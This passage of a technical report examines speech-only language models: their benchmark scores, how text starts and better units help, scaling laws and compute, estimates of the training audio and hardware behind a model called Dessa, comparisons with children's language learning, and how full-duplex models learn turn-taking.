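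Part of the reason was the small amount of language in the recordings. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same kind of gap-filling model on accurate phonetic transcripts of the same 960 hours, it scored 97.7 per cent on words but only 66.9 on grammar. A model trained on about 3,000 times more text scored 82.1 on grammar. Recognising every sound correctly would therefore have been enough for the word test but not for the grammar test.

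The benchmark also tested word meaning by comparing a model's internal features for pairs such as "abduct" and "kidnap" with human ratings of their similarity. The correlation was at most 0.05 for the best baseline on the final test and about 0.3 for the large text model.

Lakhotia and colleagues then built the first complete system of this kind that could also produce speech, using HuBERT units and 6,000 hours of audiobooks. Their model that did best on words used 100 units and scored 68.7 per cent on sWUGGY for words in LibriSpeech and 57.1 per cent on sBLIMP. They thought the grammar scores in this area were too close to chance to guide their choices.

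The speech it produced did better with human raters. On a scale from 1 to 5 for meaningfulness, they gave unprompted speech from the 200-unit version 4.01, compared with 3.91 for a system that learned from automatic transcripts. Yet the 200-unit version was worse at recognising real words than the 100-unit one. Lakhotia and colleagues suggest that the raters could not fully separate how meaningful the speech was from how clear it was, which is also difficult for anyone judging Dessa from its clips.

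AudioLM, which Borsos and colleagues trained on 60,000 hours of speech, did better with only about 300 million weights. It scored 83.7 per cent on sWUGGY for LibriSpeech words, 71.5 on the full test, and 64.7 on sBLIMP. Much larger speech models appeared over the next few years, some trained on a hundred times more recordings, but few matched its sBLIMP grammar score.

### How much a start from text helps

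Hassid and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on the warm start. Their method, TWIST, takes a trained text model, replaces its table of text tokens with a table of random numbers for the speech units, and keeps all the other weights. Training then continues on speech alone. For comparison, they trained models of the same design on the same recordings, but from random weights, which they call a cold start. The full collection was about 150,000 hours.

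Across four sets of units, the warm start raised a 350-million-weight model's scores by 2.0 to 4.0 points on sWUGGY and 1.4 to 2.4 on sBLIMP. With 1.3 billion weights, it added only about half a point on each. People also preferred the speech from the warm-started model.

Starting from a text model improved training efficiency more than final scores. The model reached the same perplexity as one started from random weights in about a quarter of the training steps. With a tenth of the recordings, it matched or beat a model started from random weights and trained on all of them. The benefit seems to come from language specifically, because starting from an image model gave worse results than starting from random weights.

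Hassid and colleagues reported StoryCloze scores only for models that started from a text model's weights. Their largest, with 13 billion weights, scored 76.4 per cent on the topic version and 55.4 on the harder one, and they saw no major transfer of meaning from the text model. Kyutai compared speech-only versions of Moshi with and without a text start, using seven billion weights and seven million hours of audio. The text start raised scores by 0.9 points on the topic version and 1.8 on the harder one, but lowered them by 0.5 on sWUGGY and 1.0 on sBLIMP.

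Starting from a text model therefore seems most useful when recordings or computing power are scarce. With millions of hours of speech, its advantage on these tests almost disappears, so Block gave up less than it might seem by doing without one, provided that it had enough recordings.

Text can help more when it influences the later training. *Align-SLM* (2024) started with TWIST models and used preference training, in which a text model judges transcripts of the speech model's output and the speech model learns to favour the better continuations. Compared with the seven-billion-weight TWIST model, the trained model gained about 4 points on sWUGGY, 3 on sBLIMP, 6 on the harder StoryCloze and nearly 13 on the topic version. Off-topic speech is easy to detect from a transcript, so it makes sense that the topic score rose most. The paper's subtitle describes the models as textless, but text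 shaped both their starting weights and their later training. If Block had used this method, it could not truthfully say that Dessa learned only from human speech.

### The best scores so far

In early 2026 the leading idea was to make units longer. *ZeroSyl* (2026) describes units about as long as a syllable, which shorten the string considerably. A model using them, trained on 6,000 hours of audiobooks, scored 60.5 per cent on sBLIMP, above two earlier syllable methods (59.1 and 56.4) but still below AudioLM. As late as October, *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) described speech-only models as weak on linguistic content, whether or not they started from a text model, and gave this as a reason to use text in training.

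A month later, *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher scores without text. First, it replaced the SpidR encoder with an improved version, SpidR 2.0, which learns good units at many of its layers instead of mainly at one. Second, it used six strings of units, each from a different layer. Units from shallower layers gave the best results on words and grammar, and units from deeper layers gave the best results on topic, so a model with only one string can't get the best results on both. At each step, GSLM2 combines the six current units into one input. For generation, a small additional network predicts the next six units one after another.

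The table gives sWUGGY scores for the full test, most of them from Higuchi and colleagues. Their sBLIMP score for the 2021 model is lower than the one its developers measured, perhaps because the two teams used different parts of the test.

| Model | Hours of speech | Text in training | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze | Harder StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakhotia and colleagues | 6,000 | none | 64.8 | 54.2 | 66.6 | 53.3 |
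| AudioLM | 60,000 | none | 71.5 | 64.7 | – | – |
| Moshi, speech only | 7 million | none | 74.8 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 56.9 |
| TWIST, 13 billion weights | 150,000 | warm start | 74.5 | 59.2 | 76.4 | 55.4 |
| *Align-SLM* | 4,000 | warm start and text judge | 77.9 | 62.3 | 86.8 | 61.1 |
| GSLM2, 1.2 billion weights | 60,000 | none | 79.3 | 71.8 | 84.5 | 57.6 |
| GSLM2, 6.5 billion weights | 6 million | none | 80.7 | 72.9 | 90.5 | 63.2 |
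| Text model, transcripts of 60,000 hours | – | text only | 83.8 | 71.5 | 89.2 | 54.6 |
| People | – | – | – | – | 90.2 | 79.9 |

The largest GSLM2 model learned from conversational English, so its training data is the most similar to Dessa's of any published model. It scores higher on all four tests than every other speech model in the comparison, including those that used text. On the topic test, it scores about the same as people, though the human score is probably a little low because raters scored each ending separately and ties did not count as correct.

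The smaller GSLM2 model even scored slightly above a text model of the same size on grammar, with 71.8 per cent against 71.5. But it did worse than the text model on two parts of LongTail-Swap, a harder test that Higuchi and colleagues adapted and that includes rare words. On pairs like "He couldn't sleep last night" and "He couldn't sleeping last night", GSLM2 got 78.5 per cent right and the text model 94.2. On agreement between words, such as "The strategist analyzes" against "The strategists analyzes", the scores were 69.9 and 85.4. A textless model can evidently learn a good deal of grammar, but has more trouble applying it to words that were rare in its training data.

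GSLM2 also lacks what listeners like about Dessa. Its units aren't designed to preserve prosody, and its synthesiser learned from 24 hours of one person reading aloud. Higuchi and colleagues used the conversational recordings in short segments, many with a single speaker, so the model was not trained on turn-taking. Without scores from Block, nobody outside the company can say whether Dessa's grammar is better or worse than GSLM2's.

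### Why the speech loses its thread

The most persistent complaint about textless models is that their phrases sound right individually but don't form a coherent whole. Lakhotia and colleagues published transcripts from one of their models at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely unit. At a low temperature, the model kept repeating "and to take in another path". At a slightly higher one, it recited garbled versions of the announcement that opens many of its training audiobooks. At a medium temperature, it produced "but it is attendant from the people to defend himself from this information", and at a high one it babbled.

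*Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* compared a speech-only model with one that also generated a stream of text slightly ahead of the sound. Both started from the same text model and trained on the same 10,000 hours of audio. Their sequences of five speech sounds matched those in real speech equally closely, which suggests the speech-only model had learned which sounds go together about as well as the other. But it was much worse at choosing words that made sense. Transcripts of its speech had a perplexity of 182 under a large text model, compared with 53 for the model with the text stream.

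Researchers have offered three main explanations: speech produces very long sequences, its sound varies in ways unrelated to the words, and the models have been trained on too little of it.

Longer sequences give a model more chances to go off course. If the chance is one in a thousand at each step, a minute of speech at 25 units a second, or 1,500 steps, has a 78 per cent chance of at least one slip. The same minute takes about 200 text tokens, which lowers the chance to 18 per cent. Long sequences also require a lot of computation in a transformer. *Long-Form Speech Generation with Spoken Language Models* (2024) presents SpeechSSM, which addresses this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, so each additional second of speech takes no more computation than the last. That makes several minutes of continuous speech practical, but the model still has to keep the right information in its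 summary.

Staying on topic is easier in a conversation than in a monologue, because the other person keeps supplying the topic. A model has to stay on topic by itself only until its turn ends. This may help Dessa, whose clips are conversations.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?*, tried to separate the effect of sequence length from that of variation in sound. They trained models of 1.1 billion weights on the same 50,000 hours of audiobooks in different forms. One form used ordinary letters, and another used one symbol for each speech sound. A third repeated each of those symbols for as long as the sound lasted, at 50 symbols a second. The last used HuBERT units at the same rate, which added the variation of real voices.

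| Form of the training data | Symbols per second | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze | Perplexity of generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 14.5 | 85.6 | 73.3 | 66.0 | 55 |
| Speech sounds | 10 | 85.8 | 74.5 | 66.6 | 69 |
| Speech sounds, repeated | 50 | 85.5 | 66.2 | 58.3 | 130 |
| HuBERT units | 50 | 50.8 | 57.3 | 52.9 | 313 |

Replacing letters with speech sounds barely lowered scores on the first three tests. Stretching the string left word recognition intact but lowered both grammar and topic scores by about eight points. Moving to real speech destroyed word recognition and lowered every other score. Wang and colleagues concluded that variation in sound does the most damage. Because a word never sounds quite the same twice, a model has trouble identifying it, and grammar and meaning depend on knowing the words.

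The direction of this result is credible, but the size of the last effect probably isn't typical. A score of 50.8 on sWUGGY is about chance, while the much smaller model from 2021 got 64.8 with about an eighth of the recordings. Wang and colleagues used 2,048 different units and kept repeated units, whereas the older model used far fewer units and removed the repeats. Hassid and colleagues also found that, at 50 units a second, 500 units gave worse word scores than 200. Some of the effect that Wang and colleagues attribute to speech itself may therefore come from how they encoded it.

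Higuchi and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing the units while keeping the model size and recordings the same. With 60,000 hours, the better encoder alone raised sBLIMP from 62.4 to 69.6 per cent and Topic StoryCloze from 75.1 to 81.0. Using six strings raised these to 71.8 and 84.5. The six-string result is also evidence against sequence length being the main problem. This version drops a step only if none of the six units has changed, so its sequences are about twice as long as those with one string. It still scored higher, even when the researchers gave both versions the same context length.

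The amount of data also matters, but it can't fully explain the scores. The speech-only version of Moshi learned from over a hundred times more speech than the smaller GSLM2 model, yet scored lower on all four tests. GSLM2 had the advantage of training on audiobooks, which resemble the clearly read test sentences, but that hardly accounts for a 12-point difference on grammar. The information that the units preserve can evidently matter more than many extra hours of speech.

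More speech improves coherence when the method stays the same. In *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap*, increasing the recordings from 10,000 to 45,000 hours lowered the speech-only model's perplexity from 182 to 149. A different speech-only system, with 7.5 billion weights and 240,000 hours of recordings, reached 53, the same as the small model with a text stream. All of these models were first trained on text, so the figures don't show how well a model trained on sound alone would perform.

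The harder StoryCloze test is the strongest support for the idea that the models need more data, or at least more varied data. A text model trained on transcripts of 60,000 hours of audiobooks scored only 54.6 per cent, which neither long strings nor varied voices can explain. GSLM2 scored 57.6 on the same recordings. With six million hours of conversation and a larger model, GSLM2 reached 63.2, still 17 points below people. Choosing a sensible ending requires knowing what people usually do and what happens next, and a model can learn this only if its recordings contain enough examples.

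## How much speech and computing power the method needs

Researchers use a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and computation, to estimate how much more speech a model would need. They train many small models, fit the formula to the results and use it to predict how a larger model would do. The prediction applies only to the method used to train the small models, and methods for speech have changed quickly.

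### The first scaling law for textless models

In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) trained more than 50 models with 20 million to 823 million weights. The models learned from up to 160,000 hours of English speech to predict HuBERT units, which came from a set of 500 at a rate of 25 a second. Nearly half of those hours were simple stories that a speech synthesiser read aloud, so the models were not quite textless by Block's standard.

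For each size, Cuervo and Marxer varied the amount of speech from 2 to 100 units per weight. They then fitted a formula that other researchers had already used for text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of units the model trains on, and L is the average loss. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict speech perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from too small a model and too little data.

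| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.87 | 521 | 1,488 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Speech | 1.73 | 13.9 | 39.8 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The text figures come from earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues. The first three columns are hard to compare because a unit of sound is not equivalent to a piece of text, but the exponents show how fast each term shrinks. Halving the second term takes about 7 times as many weights for a text model and 16 times as many for a speech model. Halving the third takes about 7 times as much data for text and 18 times as much for speech.

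Training a transformer takes roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of units of training data. For each unit, each weight requires one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and about four more operations to work out how to adjust the weight. Halving both the error due to limited model size and the error due to limited data takes about 50 times the computation in text and 290 times in speech.

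If the number of operations C is fixed, a larger model has to learn from less speech. Loss is lowest when the model's size is proportional to C^a, where a = β/(α + β) = 0.49, so size and data should grow at about the same rate. With 2 × 10^20 operations, the best choice is 463 million weights and 72 billion units, or 800,000 hours of speech, which is five times what Cuervo and Marxer had.

Models with lower loss scored better on the grammar and story tests. The scores grew in proportion to C^γ until they began to level off. Cuervo and Marxer compared γ with its value for Pythia, a family of text models. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

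| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Computation a speech model needs to match a tenfold increase in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| sBLIMP (grammar) | 0.066 | 0.021 | 1,400 times as much |
| Topic StoryCloze | 0.039 | 0.025 | 36 times as much |
| Harder StoryCloze | 0.046 | 0.017 | 500 times as much |

Cuervo and Marxer conclude that language skill grows up to three orders of magnitude more slowly in speech models than in text models. A tenfold increase in computation multiplies a text model's grammar score by 1.16, while a speech model needs a 1,400-fold increase for the same gain. The gap compounds, because matching the text model's next tenfold increase takes another 1,400-fold increase in speech.

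Cuervo and Marxer's best speech model scored 61.3 per cent on sBLIMP after about 4 × 10^20 operations, while the largest Pythia model in the comparison scored 80.0. At the fitted rate of improvement, a speech model would need roughly 300,000 times more computation to match that score. Cuervo and Marxer warn that this estimate is too low, since scores improve more slowly as they approach their maximum. Ramapuram and colleagues suspect it is too high, because the 2024 experiments kept the same training settings at every budget, which tends to make larger runs perform worse.

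Part of the difficulty may be that these models process so little language at once. A context of 2,050 units holds 82 seconds of speech, or about a dozen sentences. Cuervo and Marxer added the synthetic stories because a whole story fits in that context, and models trained on them did better on both story tests than models trained on the same amount of audiobooks.

They also tried to fit in more language by merging units that often occur together, which shortened the data by about 40 per cent. This made the test scores worse, and the score on the harder story test no longer improved with more computation. Shorter sequences did work in *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which used syllable-length units, four or five a second. These matched or beat units with a higher rate on tests of spoken language understanding and cut the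 training operations to a fifth.

### Cheaper training with help from text

In *Slamming*, Maimon, Elmakies and Adi (2025) tried to train the best speech model they could in 24 hours on one NVIDIA A5000, a graphics processor that many university laboratories can afford. Their recipe, Slam, starts from a small text model, as TWIST does, and trains it on audiobooks and synthetic stories. In the last half hour, they train the model to prefer sensible continuations to senseless ones, using 47,000 pairs they generated from written sentences.

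| Test | Prediction of the 2024 law | Slam without preference training | Slam |
|---|---|---|---|
| sBLIMP | 56.9 | 56.5 | 58.9 |
| Topic StoryCloze | 70.5 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| Harder StoryCloze | 54.1 | 55.6 | 58.0 |

The topic score was far better than the law predicts, but without preference training the grammar score was no better than predicted. Maimon, Elmakies and Adi present the whole result as far better than predicted, and their comparison also leaves out the computation used to train the original text model. Careful engineering clearly helped, because the original TWIST recipe scored only 51.5 on grammar with the same hardware and time. With about ten times the computation, Slam reached 61.1, close to the best model of Cuervo and Marxer.

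Two of the same researchers then studied a closer mixture of speech and text. In *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) took transcribed recordings and replaced some stretches of words with the matching speech units. A sequence might begin with "the cat" in text, continue in speech and end with "the mat" in text. To predict what follows each switch, the model has to connect the two forms, so it can use what it has learned from text when it processes speech.

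Their largest model had seven billion weights and used about 7 × 10^20 operations. It scored 88.3 per cent on the topic test and 66.7 on the harder story test, compared with 78.0 and 56.7 for the best model of Cuervo and Marxer, which used a little over half as much computation. Its grammar score was slightly lower, at 59.8 compared with 61.3. Text evidently helps a speech model learn about the world more than it helps with grammar. The story score is somewhat inflated, because the test used the same synthetic voice as the training stories. With four other voices, it fell to 60.3.

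Both papers summarize the 2024 result as speech needing about three times more data than text. This is probably a misreading of 3.14, the ratio between the two grammar exponents, which applies as a power, not a multiplier.

If Block's description is accurate, Dessa could not have used most of these savings, because they depend on text. The team could still have used better training settings and better units.

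### What the 2026 results changed

Better units mattered most. The exponent in Cuervo and Marxer's 2024 scaling law implies that raising the sBLIMP score from 61.3 to 71.8 takes about 1,900 times more computation. The smaller GSLM2 model reached 71.8 with 60,000 hours of audiobooks. It would have had to go through those recordings thousands of times to use 1,900 times the computation of the 2024 model. The 2024 law describes only one kind of unit, so it doesn't set a limit on learning language from sound.

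In April 2026, Ramapuram and colleagues concluded that scaling speech-only models further was impractical without a new representation, a new way of modelling speech, or help from text. GSLM2 came out seven months later and used a new representation, so its results don't contradict that conclusion.

But GSLM2 is not designed to reproduce a speaker's voice, and a model that does so has more to learn. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that used the codec Mimi and the same amount of computation, 3 × 10^20 operations. The model that predicted only the first code in each frame, which carries most of the words, scored 58.6 per cent on sBLIMP and 72.1 on sWUGGY. The model that predicted all eight codes scored 50.9 on sBLIMP, a grammar test on which guessing would score about the same, and 59.0 on sWUGGY.

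More computation improved results only slowly. Their largest model, SODA, has four billion weights and took 1.3 × 10^22 operations to train. It scored 52.4 on grammar, even though its training included transcripts and other text. SODA predicts the codes one at a time, 100 for each second of audio. Kyutai's speech-only version of Moshi, which uses a smaller network to predict the separate codes, scored 59.9. For a model that has to produce laughs and gasps as well as speech, the way it predicts codes may matter more than the amount of computation.

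Generating natural-sounding audio seems to take little computing power. In Ramapuram and colleagues' spectrogram experiments, most automatic ratings of audio quality matched those of real recordings at low levels of computation, but the sequences of speech sounds kept getting more realistic as the models grew. A voice as convincing as Dessa's is therefore weak evidence of how much language the model has learned.

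Researchers disagree on whether extra computing power should go into a larger model or more speech. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 268 training runs on text, images and sound, and found that audio benefits more from a larger model than from more data. Manakul and colleagues trained 64 models and found the reverse.

| Study | What the model predicts | Text in training | Where extra computing power should go |
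|---|---|---|---|
| Cuervo and Marxer | HuBERT units, 25 a second | synthetic stories only | size and data equally |
| Maimon and colleagues | HuBERT units and text | yes | mostly size |
| Manakul and colleagues | Mimi codes, 100 a second, and text | yes | more to data |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | codec codes, 40 a second, with text and images | yes | more to size |
| Ramapuram and colleagues | spectrograms, 80 frames a second | none | more to size |

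The differences probably come from the representations and from how much text each model could draw on. Ramapuram and colleagues also found that with larger compute budgets, a wide range of model sizes gives nearly the same loss, so the choice of size matters less. That would suit Block, which needed a model small enough for a laptop.

### How many hours Dessa may have heard

Block indicates the size of its speech collection only by claiming "hundreds of times fewer words" than large language models, so any figure in hours is an estimate that depends on which text model Block meant.

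If that model read 10 trillion words, and "hundreds of times fewer" means 100 to 900 times fewer, Dessa's training audio contained about 11 to 100 billion words. At 9,000 words an hour, that is 1.2 to 11 million hours of speech. Ramapuram and colleagues assume a faster rate of three words a second, which would lower the number of hours by about a sixth.

The estimate is higher for a recent text model. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words at three words for every four tokens. The conversion is rough because the training data includes program code and more than a hundred languages. The same calculation gives 3.3 million to 30 million hours. For Pythia, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens, it gives only 28,000 to 250,000 hours, but few people would now consider such a model typical.

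Several million hours of audio is a normal amount for a company to train on. Moshi learned from seven million hours, and the largest GSLM2 model from six million. Ramapuram and colleagues gathered tens of millions of hours from publicly accessible sources and filtered them down to seven million hours of mostly English conversation. The public collections with transcripts are much smaller. Manakul and colleagues used about 300,000 hours of English from two of the largest. Block did not need transcripts, although recordings with each speaker on a separate track would have been much harder to find.

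The claim about word count is believable but less remarkable than it sounds. The 60,000 hours of speech used to train the smaller GSLM2 model contain about 540 million words, nearly 20,000 times fewer than 10 trillion, and that model matched a text model of the same size on the sBLIMP grammar test. Learning grammar does not take trillions of words, spoken or written. Text models are trained on that many largely to acquire knowledge and skills, and Block has not shown how much of those Dessa has. One question Block hopes researchers will answer is how efficiently models like Dessa learn language and facts compared with text models.

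### What one rack can do in a month

NVIDIA rates the GB200 NVL72 at 360 petaflops for 16-bit arithmetic, a petaflop being 10^15 operations a second. That figure assumes a shortcut that skips half of the numbers, which developers rarely use in training, so 180 petaflops is more realistic. Large training runs often achieve about 40 per cent of the rated speed. A 30-day month has 2.6 million seconds, which gives

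180 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 operations.

The month is an assumption. With 8-bit arithmetic, the rack could do up to twice as much.

This is a lot of computing power by the standards of published speech research. The rack could repeat Cuervo and Marxer's largest run in about an hour and a half and train SODA in about two days. But it is modest compared with what leading text models use. The largest Qwen3 model uses 22 billion weights for each token, so training it on 36 trillion tokens would take the rack about two years.

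How much speech the rack can process depends on the model's size and on how many positions, or prediction steps, the model uses for each second of sound. If we also assume a model with seven billion weights, C = 6ND gives 4.4 trillion positions in the month. That is 99 million hours of speech at 12.5 positions a second, Mimi's frame rate, but only 6 million hours at 200 a second. The calculation leaves out the encoder, any smaller networks, the extra computation for attention over long sequences, and failed experiments, which probably took the team far longer than the final run.

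One three-hundredth of 10 trillion words is an estimated 3.7 million hours of speech. One pass through that much speech would take this model about 27 hours at 12.5 positions per second of audio, or 18 days at 200. Block's claim to have trained Dessa on one rack is therefore plausible even if its method was not especially efficient.

The team may have run short of speech before it ran short of computing power. If the 2024 law held this far beyond its data, the best use of the month would be to train a model with 13 billion weights on 26 million hours of recordings. For Mimi codes at 100 a second, the trend Manakul and colleagues found suggests about 22 billion weights and 4 million hours. Both estimates extrapolate several hundred times past the largest runs they are based on, so they mainly show how strongly the best model size and amount of speech depend on the representation.

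A team with spare computing power can train on the same recordings again, but researchers disagree about how much this helps. By Cuervo and Marxer's formula for repeated data, five passes help about as much as one pass through 4.7 times as much new speech. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the benefit shrinks much faster. In their experiments, five passes through five billion audio tokens did worse than one pass through about 15 billion different tokens, and passes after the second added almost nothing. Their models also learned text and used codec codes, so the result may not apply to a speech-only model with cleaner units. If it does, Block would have gained little from running the rack for longer without finding more conversations.

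### What fits on a laptop

Block's statement that Dessa runs on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip gives a rough upper limit on the model's size. To generate each step, an ordinary model has to read all its weights from memory. The speed of the memory therefore limits the number of weights:

N ≤ memory speed / (steps per second × bytes per weight)

According to Apple, the slower version of the M4 Max can read 410 gigabytes a second from memory, or about 33 gigabytes per step at 12.5 steps a second. That allows 16 billion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Developers often compress a finished model to about four bits a weight, usually with a small loss of quality, which would allow four times as many weights.

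| Positions per second | Speech a 7-billion-weight model could process in a month on the rack | Largest model for the laptop, 16 bits a weight | Largest model for the laptop, 4 bits a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 99 million hours | 16 billion weights | 66 billion weights |
| 25 | 49 million hours | 8 billion | 33 billion |
| 50 | 25 million hours | 4 billion | 16 billion |
| 100 | 12 million hours | 2 billion | 8 billion |
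| 200 | 6 million hours | 1 billion | 4 billion |

The real limits are lower, because no program gets the full speed of the memory and a live conversation needs some time to spare. The weights in the first row would also fill 33 of the 36 gigabytes of memory in the cheapest M4 Max laptop, leaving almost no room for the conversation so far or the operating system. However, some models use only a fraction of their weights at each step, so they could be larger than the limits in the table, as long as they fit into memory.

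A seven-billion-weight model at 200 positions a second would not run in real time on this laptop, even after compression. The largest model that could do so at that rate has about four billion weights, and the rack could train it on nearly 11 million hours of audio in a month. That covers the whole range of hours estimated from 10 trillion words. Block's three claims, about words, training hardware and the laptop, are therefore consistent under quite different assumptions about Dessa's design. A model with a few billion weights and a low frame rate would easily satisfy all three.

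### The comparison with babies

A baby learning to talk hears far less speech than Dessa was trained on, although Block compares the two. At 9,000 words an hour, a child who hears one to three hours of speech a day would hear 13 to 39 million words by the fourth birthday. The BabyLM challenge is a competition to train language models on an amount of language closer to a child's. Its training collection has under 100 million words, most of them transcribed speech, according to *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023).

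If Dessa was trained on 11 to 100 billion spoken words, that is roughly 300 to 8,000 times as many as such a four-year-old has heard. This ratio is probably at least as large as the ratio between the number of words used to train text models and the number used to train Dessa.

Textless models trained on only as much speech as a child hears learn much less than the child does. The models that Nguyen and colleagues trained in 2020 used 960 hours of audiobooks, containing about 8.6 million words, which a child would hear in one to three years, and they learned hardly any grammar. Ramapuram and colleagues put more recent textless models at the level of a three- or four-year-old on tests of words, grammar and meaning, but those models had generally been trained on far more speech than a child of that age has heard. GSLM2 narrows this gap, though its 540 million words are still about 14 to 40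 times what a four-year-old has heard.

Audiobooks are also much easier to learn from than the speech in a household. A narrator speaks clearly into a good microphone, while a child hears people talking over one another, from other rooms and over the noise of the television. In 2023, Marvin Lavechin and colleagues tested the difference by training models of early sound learning on recordings made around children. Their study, cited in *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language* (2024), found that such models have difficulty with these recordings.

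Lavechin and colleagues also built BabySLM, a benchmark that uses words children are likely to know. *From Babble to Words* (2024) explains that the benchmark tests whether a model can recognise words and whether it prefers grammatical sentences, using short sentences that cover six simple kinds of grammar. Each grammar item exists as both text and audio, so researchers can directly compare learning from text with learning from speech. Using BabySLM, Lavechin and colleagues found that models learned less from speech than from text, and less from everyday recordings than from clean ones.

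Larger collections of household sound now exist. *BabAR* (2026) describes two speech encoders, neither of them a language model, that learned from recordings made around children all day. One learned from 4,300 hours of American English and the other from 13,000 hours in several languages. At twelve waking hours a day, these recordings, including their silences, amount to about one year and three years of a child's life.

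Children manage with so little speech partly because they have more than speech to learn from. A child who hears "cup" is often looking at one, and over many meals can connect the word with the object. A model that learns from sound alone can learn that "cup" goes with "tea" and "drink", but nothing in the recording shows it what a cup is. Sight isn't essential, since blind children also learn to talk, but they can still touch the cup, drink from it and notice what happens when they drop it.

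Children also get replies to what they say. A two-year-old who says "more" and gets a biscuit has learned something about the word, and one who says something unclear may hear an adult repeat it correctly. Adults also speak more slowly and simply to small children, which roughly matches what the child can follow. Dessa's recordings presumably contain plenty of replies, but they were replies to other people, not to Dessa. Block has not said whether the model ever practised with a partner before it was finished.

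## Learning when to speak, listen and interrupt

In conversation, a speaker must decide when to reply as well as what to say. Most voice assistants leave the timing to a separate program that detects the end of the user's turn, usually by waiting for silence. In *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling*, Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues (2022) explained that silence is a poor signal because people tend to pause for longer within their own turns than between speakers. In the telephone calls they used, the average pause within a turn lasted 0.78 seconds, and the average gap between speakers lasted 0.53 seconds. A system that waits for 0.8 seconds of silence therefore replies more slowly than most people, but still interrupts anyone who stops to think for a full second.

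Better detectors, such as the one in Kyutai's cascade Unmute, also try to predict whether the person has finished. But they still divide the conversation into turns, and a lot of conversation doesn't fit that pattern. Listeners say "mm-hm" without wanting a turn, and people often start replying before the other person has stopped.

### A clock in place of the detector

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D2*, use one formula for turn-based and full-duplex systems:

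p(Y | X) = ∏ p(Y_i | X_i, H_i)

Here X_i is what the user says in interval i, Y_i is what the system says in response, and H_i is everything before that. In a turn-based system, an interval is one complete turn by the user, so the system needs a way to detect when the turn ends. In a full-duplex system, every interval has the same short length (80 milliseconds in Moshi), and the system produces output in each one, even if that output is silence.

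A model can learn this from two-channel recordings, which keep each speaker on a separate track. An encoder turns the tracks into two strings of units, a and b, that run in step. The model then learns to predict both:

p(a, b) = ∏ p(a_t | past) · p(b_t | past)

The past includes both speakers' units before step t, so each prediction can depend on what the other person has said, but not on what they are saying in that step. This simplification is reasonable because nobody reacts to a sound within 80 milliseconds. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the product, as for a single speaker.

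Two seconds of an invented conversation make 25 steps at Moshi's rate:

| Steps | Seconds | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.0–0.4 | "so we" | silence |
| 6–10 | 0.4–0.8 | "missed" | "mm-hm" |
| 11–15 | 0.8–1.2 | "the last" | silence |
| 16–20 | 1.2–1.6 | "train" | "oh" |
| 21–25 | 1.6–2.0 | silence | "no" |

At step 6, Ben's track changes from silence to the start of "mm-hm". The model had probably given this a low probability, since Ben could have made the sound at several other moments or not at all. Training raises that probability a little. Anna keeps talking for the next few steps, so the model also learns that "mm-hm" doesn't make the other person stop.

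Ben's "oh" at step 16 overlaps with "train". To predict it, the model has to pick up signs that Anna is about to finish, such as the grammar of "missed the last" and perhaps a falling pitch. Anna then goes silent and Ben continues, which teaches the model how people pass the turn to each other. The data has no labels for turns, backchannels or interruptions. A transcript in turn order would have kept "so we missed the last train" and "oh no", but lost the timing and quite possibly the "mm-hm".

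In a live conversation, the user supplies one of the two strings. At each step, the model reads Anna's real units from the microphone and samples only Ben's. It may still calculate what Anna is likely to say next, without playing the result. If Dessa works this way, it could use that prediction to complete a user's sentence, as in the clip where a person forgets a film title and Dessa supplies it.

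The clock also limits how long each step can take. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *An LLM Is All You Need* that a system with 80-millisecond steps has to finish the work for each step within 80 milliseconds, even while it is silent, or unprocessed sound piles up. If each step took 88 milliseconds, the system would finish processing a minute of sound six seconds late. Block says Dessa runs faster than real time, which would avoid this problem. That speed alone doesn't determine how soon Dessa answers, which also depends on the length of a step and on what the model learned about when people reply.

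### Dessa's closest published ancestor

Nguyen and colleagues built dGSLM, the first textless model that could generate both sides of a conversation. They trained it on Fisher, a collection of more than 16,000 English telephone calls of about ten minutes each. The calls total 2,000 hours and roughly 12 million words, with each caller recorded on a separate channel.

They first trained a HuBERT encoder on the calls themselves, because conversation contains laughter and hesitations that audiobooks lack. On Fisher recordings with different speakers, it confused similar speech sounds 8.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.6 per cent for a HuBERT trained on audiobooks. They sorted its features into 500 distinct units to leave room for sounds that aren't words, and represented each second of audio with 50 units.

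The language model consists of two linked transformers, one for each caller. Both use the same weights, so the model treats the callers alike. Each transformer applies ordinary attention to its own caller's earlier units. In the top four of its six layers, it also applies cross-attention to the other transformer's internal features, which provide information about the other caller's speech.

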